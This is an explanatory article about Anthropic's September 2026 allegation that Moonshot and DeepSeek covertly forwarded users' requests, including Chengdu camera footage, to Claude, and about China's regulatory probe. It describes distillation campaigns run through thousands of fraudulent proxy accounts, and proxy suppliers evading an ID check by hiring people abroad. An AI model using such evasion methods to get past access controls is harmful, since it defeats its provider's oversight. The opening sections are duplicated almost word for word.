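# Military-facility data allegedly forwarded to Claude, and China's investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot

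## What was the dispute about before military data came into it?

On 10 September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic alleged that two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had forwarded their users' requests to its model Claude without telling the users. One request that it attributed to Moonshot contained footage from street cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them outside Chinese military facilities. Within two weeks news organisations reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over data that may have reached the United States. By then American companies and officials had been accusing Chinese AI developers of copying American models, a separate allegation, for more than a year and a half.

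Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks. People use Claude through a chat window, and software sends it requests through an interface called an API. The strongest Claude model on general sale in the summer of 2026 was Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up that became famous in January 2025 with a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost. The model's release rattled US stock markets (Michigan Public, 2026).

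Moonshot is a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models. It released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 16 July 2026. *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (Zhang, 2026) reports that K3 came just behind Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests, and that demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new members three days after the launch. About 70 percent of the company's revenue comes from businesses whose software uses its models through an API, rather than from people chatting with Kimi. K3 was also cheap by American standards. Fortune (2026) put its price at $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), compared with $50 for Fable.

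The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), polices online content and enforces much of the country's data law. It had no visible part in the dispute over copying, in which the Commerce Ministry and the embassy in Washington spoke for China.

### Distillation, ordinary and "illicit"

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty code. Its engineers write ten thousand short programs with a mistake in each, send them to the stronger model, and save its repairs. They then train their own model on the pairs of faulty and repaired programs, adjusting its parameters until it produces similar repairs. Their model gains some of the stronger model's skill, even though the engineers have access only to its answers and not to its inner workings.

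The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's work. The weaker model writes several answers to a question, the stronger one scores each against a list of criteria, and training makes the weaker model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning, while learning from worked examples, such as the repaired programs, is called supervised fine-tuning. Both are used mainly in post-training, which is relevant to the argument over Kimi K3. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, describes post-training as the phase in which developers refine a model that has already been trained on much of the public internet.

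Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's first public case against the Chinese labs, calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. It gives the example of a developer distilling its own large model into a smaller one that costs customers less. Anthropic used "illicit" only for a competitor using the method to get another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. In the cases it described, the competitors had also got in through fraudulent accounts, against its terms of service and regional restrictions. The training looks the same in legitimate and illicit distillation, so the label depends on who is distilling whose model and how they obtained access.

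The White House later made nearly the same distinction. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" but that large-scale, covert distillation was unacceptable. But a Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough for a court to act.

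### A model that Anthropic will not sell in China

Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China. Since September 2025 it has also refused Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. According to the researcher Zilan Qian, this rule applies to any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in China. Anthropic gave security as the reason in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025): Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so the worry at that point was that data would end up with the Chinese state.

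Many people in China use Claude anyway. Qian (2026), who works at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the proxy services that give them access. A proxy service, known in Chinese as a transfer station, runs a server outside China and controls a stock of Claude accounts. Customers change one address in their software, pay in Chinese currency through WeChat or Alipay, and send requests to that server. The server passes each request to Anthropic as if it came from one of the proxy's own accounts, then returns the answer. Prices go as low as a tenth of Anthropic's. Operators keep them low by collecting free credits in bulk, splitting one flat-rate subscription among many customers, secretly substituting a cheaper model and, in some cases, using accounts bought with stolen cards.

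According to Qian, the proxies' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI labs. She argued that both Anthropic and the White House had misread the business by treating proxies as something a few Chinese labs had designed for extraction. I think her point matters more for evidence than for blame, because a request from a proxy account could come from a lab's engineers or from a student in Wuhan.

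## What was the dispute about before military data came into it?

On 10 September 2026 the American AI company Anthropic alleged that two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had passed their users' requests to its model Claude without telling the users. One request that it attributed to Moonshot contained footage from street cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside Chinese military facilities. Within two weeks news organisations reported that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies over data that may have reached the United States. By then Americans had spent more than a year and a half accusing Chinese AI developers of copying American models.

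Anthropic, a San Francisco company, makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write computer code and carry out tasks. People use Claude through a chat window, and other software uses it through an interface called an API. The strongest Claude model on general sale in the summer of 2026 was Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek is a Chinese start-up that became famous in January 2025 with a model that could compete with American ones at a fraction of the cost. Its release rattled US markets (Michigan Public, 2026).

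Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). In tests it came just behind Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *China's Moonshot AI Responds to Elon Musk's Grok 4.5 Claim* (Zhang, 2026). Demand was so heavy that Moonshot stopped taking new members three days after the launch. About 70 percent of the company's revenue comes from its API, which other businesses build into their own software. K3 was also cheap by American standards. Fortune (2026) put its price at $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or a piece of one), against $50 for Fable.

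The regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, or CAC, which polices online content and enforces much of the country's data law. The Commerce Ministry and the embassy in Washington spoke for China in the dispute over copying.

### Distillation, ordinary and "illicit"

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing faulty code. Its engineers write ten thousand short programs with a mistake in each, send them to the stronger model, and save its repairs. They then train their own model on the programs and repairs, adjusting its parameters until it produces similar repairs. Their model gains some of the stronger model's skill, even though the engineers see only the stronger model's answers and not its inner workings.

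The stronger model can also score several of the weaker model's answers to a question against a list of criteria. Training then makes the weaker model more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. This is called reinforcement learning, while training on worked examples, such as the repaired programs, is called supervised fine-tuning. Both are part of what the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2026) describes as post-training, the phase in which developers refine a model that has already been trained on much of the public internet.

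Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company's public case against three Chinese labs, calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method. In its standard example, a developer distils its own large model into a smaller one that costs customers less. Anthropic reserved "illicit" for competitors who use the method to get another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. In the cases it described, the competitors had also used fraudulent accounts to get access, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. So although the training looks the same either way, whether Anthropic calls it illicit depends on who is distilling whose model and how they got access.

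The White House later made nearly the same distinction. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" but that large-scale, covert distillation was unacceptable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law gives a clear, usable definition of distillation.

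### A model that Anthropic does not sell in China

Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China. Since September 2025 it has also refused Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere, which had been gaining access through foreign subsidiaries. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic cited security as the reason, because the law in countries like China can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. Its concern about data at that point was that the Chinese state would obtain it.

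Many people in China use Claude anyway. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described how they get access. A proxy service, known in Chinese as a transfer station, runs a server outside China and controls a stock of Claude accounts. Customers pay in Chinese currency through WeChat or Alipay and change one address in their software so that their requests go to that server. The server forwards each request to Anthropic through one of the proxy's accounts and returns the answer. Prices go as low as a tenth of Anthropic's own. Operators keep them low by collecting free credits in bulk, splitting one flat-rate subscription among many customers, secretly substituting a cheaper model and, in some cases, paying with stolen cards. When Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026, suppliers got around the check through agents who recruit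 people in poorer countries to complete it in person.

According to Qian, proxy customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists. Qian argued that Anthropic and the White House were both wrong to treat proxies as something a few Chinese labs designed for extraction, because those labs are only a handful of the buyers in a much larger market. A request from a proxy account could come from a lab's engineers or from a student, so the account alone is not enough to attribute the request to a particular company. Anthropic itself described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

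### The American complaint

Suspicion of DeepSeek began with its breakthrough. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and OpenAI made similar allegations in a February 2026 letter to US lawmakers, Michigan Public reported.

Anthropic gave figures for its own complaint on 23 February. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (an exchange is one request to a model and its response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese lab, MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000, less than one percent of the total, although American officials usually name it first.

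Most of the traffic Anthropic described consisted of tasks the labs had set. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt, which told Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt would look harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts revealed the campaign. Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and compose politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Moonshot targeted coding, data analysis, computer vision and "agentic" work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. Later it tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

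Anthropic attributed the accounts to the labs with "high confidence", based on internet addresses, payment and timing patterns, and metadata, the technical details that travel with a request. It said the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that industry partners had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms. These are the right kinds of evidence for tracing accounts that use proxies, so outsiders have reason to take the charge seriously. But they cannot check it, because Anthropic released its conclusions without the underlying records. Anthropic also used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it had long supported.

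In April the complaint became government policy. On the 22nd the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible for such extraction and authorise sanctions against them, and the next day Kratsios signed a memorandum on the subject (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). He wrote to federal agencies about campaigns "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" (ASIS International, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He also wrote that companies that build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their own models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*).

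A day after the memorandum, the State Department sent a cable to its posts worldwide. The cable, which Reuters saw and GMA News reported in *US State Dept orders global warning about alleged China AI thefts*, told diplomats to warn foreign governments about the risks of using distilled models. It mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Washington sent a separate protest to Beijing, weeks before Trump was due to visit. In June, according to Caixin Global, Anthropic took a further accusation to the Senate, against Alibaba and involving some 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

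The dispute escalated after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Six days later, on 22 July, Kratsios wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable". According to Chiacu's report for Reuters, he also alleged in the post that Moonshot had acquired servers with advanced Nvidia chips and used them in Thailand, probably to train its models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (2026). Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios offered no evidence that Fable's outputs had been used to train K3. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, who had a commercial interest in making a similar accusation, said it was too early to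 tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's.

The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked on X that, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on the 15th, Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, "Guinness World Record stuff". Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, collected similar reactions from AI specialists, some of whom added that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. The day before Kratsios's post, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, had credited K3's leap to three of the company's own techniques, including a training method that he said got the benefit of 40 trillion tokens of data out of 20 trillion.

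The fifteen-day argument rules out the idea that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. One expert told SiliconANGLE (2026) that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI went further and doubted that distillation explains much any more. If it did, he argued, everyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs, and they have not.

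But Kratsios had alleged only that Moonshot used Fable in K3's development, and distilled data can be added during post-training, near the end. There was also more time than the joke implied, because Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June. The model became broadly available on 1 July, after Washington had dropped export controls on it, a reversal that Lawfare discussed. Someone with early access would have had about five weeks. Fable could have made a limited contribution to K3 in that time, but a decisive one is hard to believe. Nothing public showed which of the two Kratsios meant.

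On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report on user data, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued the longest version of the complaint. Their joint advisory accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. This table takes its details from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the fullest summary of the individual charges.

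| Company | American models it allegedly distilled | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Several Claude models from 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 variants, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training data for R1 and V3, including legal work, written reasoning and agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, GPT-4o for Kimi K2, other Claude, GPT and Gemini models | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
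| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and agentic work in its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet and Opus, Gemini | Training its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 variants | Coding and agentic work in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The list is specific, but its DeepSeek row is odd. Every model in that row except the GPT-4 variants came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Those later models could only have been used to train later versions of R1 and V3, so they do little to support the agencies' other claim about DeepSeek, that its famous $5.6 million training cost for V3 was misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data.

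The agencies largely confirmed the methods that Anthropic and Qian had described. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported that the companies spread requests over many accounts, cloud providers and resellers, some of which automatically strip out identifying metadata, and that their systems switched to another route when a provider blocked one. The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but not that the government directed them, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory even of awareness.

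### Beijing's answers

China's Commerce Ministry replied twice at length. Its first statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), came on 27 July in response to the threat of sanctions over Kimi K3. The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and legal backing, and it cited the short interval between the American and Chinese releases, as Xian had. It added that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that nearly 200 American start-ups had urged Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models. It called the American position a double standard and "a classic case of hegemonic behavior".

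On 9 September, the day after the advisory, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce (2026) made the case more fully. It said that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another, and that it helps poorer countries share in the benefits of AI. It accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' profits. According to the ministry, those companies abused their position by writing unfair terms into their user agreements, "such as broad geographic restrictions", and the distillation allegations looked like an attempt to give those terms official approval. The ministry offered talks and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

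The ministry was right about American practice. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its model Inkling, which it released on 15 July, and the coding start-up Cursor used Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, Fortune reported. What Thinking Machines did is distillation in the plain sense. Much of the American industry also disliked its government's tone. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive asked policymakers, in a published letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised taking of data, according to Caixin Global.

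The comparison leaves out a difference in access, though. Moonshot publishes its models for others to download and build on, whereas Anthropic sells access to Claude under terms that exclude Chinese companies. An American developer can train on Kimi's outputs without creating thousands of fake accounts. The ministry did not address that difference in its July statement. In September it disputed the legitimacy of Anthropic's terms, which is a stronger reply but fits awkwardly with a denial. If the restrictions are illegitimate, evading them is not a serious wrong, and there is less need to insist that nobody did. Neither statement addresses the 24,000 accounts or the metadata that Anthropic said had led it to named researchers.

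The two governments were arguing over whether Chinese companies had stolen capabilities from American AI companies. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* summarized the agencies' stated concern that Chinese companies were closing the technology gap without paying for the research, computing power and electricity behind American models, and that better Chinese models would strengthen China's military and its cyberattacks. Anthropic had added in February that copied models were unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. Beijing denied the theft and defended distillation, and the dispute gave it no reason to ask what data Chinese companies might have sent abroad while using the technique.

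Qian had come nearest to that question in the spring, when she wrote about the proxy trade. She said that every request sent through a proxy sits on the operator's server, where it can be sold to model trainers or fraudsters. But she was writing about people who had chosen to buy Claude through a reseller. Anthropic alleged that the requests in its 10 September report came from people who thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek.

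## What did Anthropic say about military facilities?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report, is 154 pages long, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. It covers the Chengdu footage in three sentences near the end. Most of the report is about people who deliberately used Claude for hacking, fraud, surveillance or weapons work, and whom Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The last chapter, on distillation, goes through the Chinese labs in turn and gives examples of what users' forwarded requests contained, two for Moonshot and three for DeepSeek. Only one of the five, a Moonshot example, mentions Chinese military facilities.

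### One person on hundreds of cameras

Anthropic assessed the user in that example as "likely affiliated with the PLA" (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces). The user opened what they thought was Kimi, loaded data about one person from a CCTV archive, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The data included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, the capital of Sichuan province. Some cameras were outside PLA facilities. Others were outside institutes affiliated with the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of military electronics, or outside a major state-owned enterprise that Anthropic did not name.

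The military sites were therefore the background to a file about someone's movements. Anthropic did not describe footage from inside a base, or plans, documents or communications. A camera across the road from a barracks records the gate, the traffic and whoever walks past, and a pedestrian could see most of that. A foreign reader could still learn more from the archive than from walking past, because fixed cameras keep recording and can catch when vehicles come and go. Footage from hundreds of cameras also reveals where they are and how closely their operator can follow one person across a city. The request also revealed whom the user was watching. These are guesses based on what such cameras normally record, because Anthropic did not discuss what anyone could learn from the material.

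The word "likely" applies to the user. Anthropic did not say who ran the cameras, who owned the archive, or whether the tracked person had any connection to the sites. Its heading for the example, "PLA-affiliated surveillance activity", omits "likely" and so sounds more certain than the text.

It is unknown how Anthropic judged the Chengdu user's affiliation. Elsewhere in the report, it gave at least some of its reasons for such judgements. For example, it linked one hacking group to Russian espionage by citing an operator's language and online handle, the choice of targets and earlier public reporting. It gave nothing comparable for the Chengdu user. The account details can't have helped much, since Moonshot's forwarded requests came through fraudulent accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic probably relied on the contents of the request, including its wording,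 the file and the places in it. Such contents could justify "likely", but a police officer or a contractor following somebody through the same streets might have produced much the same file.

Anthropic expressed more confidence about the labs. It attributed the distillation campaigns to specific Chinese companies "with high confidence", the phrase it had used in February. That phrase applies to the claim that the traffic was Moonshot's, but not to the identity of Moonshot's customer.

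Anthropic wrote of "surveillance data" in one sentence and "video surveillance" in another, but did not say whether the user uploaded clips, still frames, or extracts from the archive with some images attached. This affects how serious the example is. Full recordings from hundreds of cameras would be an enormous amount of data to put into an AI model, so it seems more plausible that the user uploaded a selection, which might show very little of any military site.

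Anthropic also didn't say how Claude responded. Claude may have refused. But Anthropic says Moonshot showed Claude's responses to users as Kimi's, and if Claude answered and that happened here, it may have helped someone with probable military ties decide whether a person was acting suspiciously. That is close to the kind of use Anthropic condemned in its chapter on surveillance.

### Working passwords and a police tool

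The second Moonshot example does not involve the military. An engineer used Kimi to build an internal system for a major state-owned enterprise, and in doing so exposed internal code and live credentials (passwords or access keys that still work) from several major Chinese companies, including well-known technology companies. Anthropic did not explain why one engineer had access keys from several companies, but a system that connects to other companies' services ordinarily needs a key for each of them.

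DeepSeek's three examples are a mixed group:

- An employee of a Chinese technology company asked what they believed was DeepSeek to analyse internal documents. These included the full specifications of a flagship AI programme, its organisational structure and its strategic objectives.
- An IT operator was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defence. The requests exposed live credentials for a Russian government database.
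- Engineers were building a case-management system for the Public Security Bureau, or police, of a Chinese city. One of them made a tool that uses a citizen's national ID number to compare that person's movements with police records.

Only the Russian example of the three has a military connection, and that connection is looser than Anthropic's heading, "Russian defense agency", suggests. Anthropic did not say that the operator worked for the agency, that the database belonged to the agency, or that it held military information. In the police example, Anthropic did not say whether Claude received real citizens' records or only the code for handling them. Code alone would show how a city's police match ID numbers to movements, which is sensitive, but would not expose any particular person.

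The credentials look more dangerous in a hostile reader's hands than the footage. Someone with a working password could get into a database and take whatever was there, at least until its owner changed the password. The footage, which shows what happened outside some buildings, has had more attention because of whose buildings they were.

It is also unclear how Anthropic knew that the credentials were live. It could have known this without trying them. When a language model helps to build or repair a system, the program around it often logs in to a service and sends the result back to the model, and a record of a successful login would show that the credentials worked. Anthropic did not say whether it relied on such a record.

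### Missing dates and numbers

Anthropic didn't date any of the five examples. It gave periods only for the traffic as a whole, May to July 2026 for Moonshot and 14 days in July for DeepSeek. The Chengdu request probably falls within the Moonshot period, but Anthropic didn't say so. A date would help identify which service the user thought they were using. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, so the user may have thought they were asking an earlier model.

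Anthropic said that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 customer requests over ten days, but it did not say how many customers sent them, how many of the requests contained anything sensitive, or how many other users it suspected of military ties. One customer running automated software could account for thousands of requests, so the total does not show how many people were affected.

Anthropic's figure of "hundreds of end users in at least a dozen languages" most likely describes Xiaomi's users, so it does not show how many Kimi users had their requests forwarded. The figure comes from an overview covering DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi together, which mentions these users' names, email addresses and company data. Anthropic used nearly the same words for Xiaomi's users in its separate account of that company, and nothing like them under Moonshot or DeepSeek. Xiaomi's conduct was also different,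 because Anthropic found no sign that the company had shown Claude's answers to its users. Xiaomi had saved their conversations with its own MiMo models and sent them to Claude later to make training data. This is replay, whereas forwarding means sending on a user's request and giving the user the other model's answer.

Anthropic introduced the examples for both companies with the word "include", so it may have had others. It also described the report's cases in general as the most notable and novel activity it had found, rather than typical misuse. If it chose the user data examples by the same standard, the Chengdu footage was probably among the most striking things it had seen in Moonshot's traffic and was willing to publish. This is weak evidence against the idea that the forwarded requests were full of Chinese military secrets, since a company might keep more serious findings out of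 a public report.

### Did the users know?

Anthropic's case against Moonshot and DeepSeek depends partly on secrecy, and on that point its wording changes from one passage to the next.

| Whose knowledge | Anthropic's wording | How firmly it put this |
|---|---|---|
| Users of labs that rerouted requests | "without the knowledge or permission of those users" | As fact |
| Moonshot's customers | Moonshot "silently forwarded" their requests | As fact |
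| Moonshot's customers, later in the same account | "We do not know if Moonshot notified their customers" | As unknown |
| The engineer building the state-owned enterprise's system | "had no way of knowing" | As fact |
| DeepSeek's customers | DeepSeek relayed exchanges "without informing" them | As fact |
| DeepSeek's customers, in the next sentence | "likely not made aware" | As probable |
| The Chinese technology company | "almost certainly not made aware" | As nearly certain |

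Some of this can be reconciled. "Silently" may mean that a user who typed a question to Kimi got an answer under Kimi's name, with nothing on the screen mentioning Claude. Moonshot could still have notified customers elsewhere, for example in a contract. A business that builds Kimi into its own software might have agreed to a clause about outside models that its staff and its own customers never saw. Anthropic also wrote that the labs' practices were likely inconsistent with their own terms of service, so it had presumably read the public terms and found no such permission in them, but it could not see any private agreement.

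The sentence about the engineer is harder to defend. If Anthropic did not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers, it could not know that this customer had no way of finding out. The admission of ignorance is more reliable than the claim about the engineer because it weakens Anthropic's own complaint. It is still more likely that Moonshot forwarded the data secretly. If it had told Chinese customers that it was sending their data to an American competitor that refuses to serve China, it would have had trouble keeping them, and the news would have been hard to contain.

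If Anthropic's account is true, the footage went abroad whether or not Moonshot gave notice. But a user who had been told and still loaded the Chengdu archive would share the blame.

### From five cases to one phrase

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, published on the day of the report, led with espionage, surveillance and weapons. From the forwarded material, it mentioned only the Russian credentials and left out the Chengdu example. It also covered six cases in which people had used Claude to write software for weapons, three of them in China. Those cases come from another chapter of the report and are unrelated to the forwarding, though the two are easy to confuse.

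A day later, the Indian outlet Free Press Journal wrote in the subheading of *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* that Chinese labs had exposed "sensitive military and government data". The article itself, which drew on Bloomberg, kept the hedge about the user's affiliation and described the person on the Chengdu cameras. But it left out that some of the cameras were outside military facilities, a detail readers needed to judge the word "military" in the subheading.

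Taiwan's Liberty Times (自由時報) was much more careful in its article than in its headline. In the headline of *習近平會氣瘋！偷用美國AI大翻車 解放軍敏感資料竟自動送上門* (2026), the newspaper predicted that Xi Jinping would be furious and announced that sensitive PLA data had delivered itself to the door. The article described the user as someone suspected of links to the PLA, said the cameras were near PLA facilities, and reported Anthropic's admission that it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

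*Kradli AI, by dogonić Zachód. Przypadkiem oddali Amerykanom państwowe i wojskowe tajemnice*, published in Polish by iMagazine on 13 September 2026, went furthest beyond what Anthropic had said. According to its headline, the Chinese companies accidentally gave state and military secrets to the Americans. Anthropic had reported one probable PLA affiliate, whom the article described as a user with definite links to the army. The introduction described military engineers, police officers and government employees sending recordings from secret surveillance to California, but Anthropic had not described anyone as a military engineer or police officer, or called the cameras secret. The article correctly linked the footage to Moonshot and the Russian credentials to DeepSeek.

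When news of the Chinese investigation broke on 22 September, reporters' short summaries merged the two companies' examples. The subheading of ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026), an Israeli report, named DeepSeek and Moonshot together, gave their combined traffic as more than 35 million interactions, and said that some real users' queries had gone to Claude, including "information related to military facilities". Each of these claims has some basis in what Anthropic wrote, but together they would naturally lead readers to conclude that both companies had leaked information about bases. Anthropic had attributed to one of them a file that included views from outside some bases. Further down, ynet was more exact, attributing the forwarding of real queries to Moonshot and warning that most of the 35 million interactions were not users' questions.

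*媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also merged the two companies' cases. Citing Western coverage, it said Beijing feared that the two companies had exposed sensitive Chinese military, police and corporate data to the American side. In Anthropic's examples, the military data came from a Moonshot user and the police data from DeepSeek users, while both companies' users exposed corporate data. Sputnik did not mention the Russian credentials.

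Anthropic had made the merging easier by describing three labs together in its overview, where it wrote that the exchanges included sensitive information from "state-affiliated actors". The examples may also have influenced the regulator. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) quotes Jing Yang, one of the two reporters who first reported the story for The Information. Yang wrote that the CAC had summoned all seven companies in the report but "quickly zeroed in on DeepSeek and Moonshot due to the examples". Anthropic had attributed more than six times as much traffic to Alibaba as to Moonshot but had given no example of an Alibaba user's data.

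## How would a question put to Kimi or DeepSeek reach Claude?

A question typed into Kimi normally goes to Moonshot's servers, where a Kimi model writes the answer. Anthropic did not publish the full path of any request that went to Claude instead, but Qian's description of the proxy trade and Anthropic's account of Moonshot are enough to reconstruct a likely one.

### From the user's screen to Claude and back

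Take a programmer in Shenzhen whose company pays for Kimi, and who wants to know why a payment program rejects some orders.

1. The programmer types the question into a coding harness, a program that lets a language model read files and run commands. The harness adds the faulty file and sends everything to Moonshot, with a key that identifies the company's Kimi account.
2. Moonshot's server accepts the request and charges the company for it. Instead of passing it to a Kimi model, the server sends it to a proxy service outside China.
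3. The proxy sends the request to Anthropic through one of the Claude accounts it controls. Anthropic counted 5,380 such accounts over ten days of Moonshot's forwarding.
4. Claude writes an answer on Anthropic's servers. Moonshot sent the vast majority of these requests to Opus, a line of Claude models less powerful than Fable. Anthropic's systems see the proxy's account as the customer, so the programmer's name appears only if it is somewhere in the request.
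5. The answer returns through the proxy to Moonshot and then to the programmer's screen. A reply from Claude's API includes a label naming the model, so Moonshot would have to change the label or copy only the text.

Anthropic reported the proxy accounts, the use of Opus and the display of Claude's answers to Kimi users. The other details are based on how such systems ordinarily work. Anthropic did not explain how Moonshot chose which requests to forward.

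The programmer would have trouble noticing the switch. Resellers that secretly substitute a cheaper model for the one a customer paid for rely on the same difficulty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found signs of such substitution at some of the resellers it audited. In a case that Qian cited, a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test on which Google's own service scored almost 84. Customers sometimes notice a drop like that on difficult tasks, but someone who paid for Kimi and got Opus might not have seen any drop in quality.

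This kind of forwarding can affect only people who use the Chinese company's own service, directly or through another business's software. Moonshot and DeepSeek also publish models for others to download, and a company that runs one on its own computers sends Moonshot or DeepSeek nothing to forward. But the blogger Dubach noted in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* that Moonshot had still not released Kimi K3 for download on 19 July, three days after its launch.

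### Why a short question carries so much

The question may be the smallest part of what arrives. Claude's API ordinarily keeps no memory of a conversation, so the software using it has to send the full history with each request, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The earlier answers in that history need not have come from Claude. (A newer option, still in beta, lets the API hold a conversation for a short time.)

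If Moonshot forwarded only the tenth question in a conversation to Claude, it would normally have had to send the first nine as well, with their attachments and Kimi's replies. The user with the Chengdu footage could therefore have uploaded it well before the request that went to Claude. Kimi K3 accepts images and up to a million tokens in a single request, so a conversation can include a lot of such material.

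A coding harness sends a model much more data than a person in a chat window does, because it works in rounds. The model outputs a command to read a file, and the harness sends back the contents. The model then outputs a change, and the harness makes it, runs the program and sends back the program's output. Each round is a new request containing all the earlier rounds, including the model's own output, as *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) explains.

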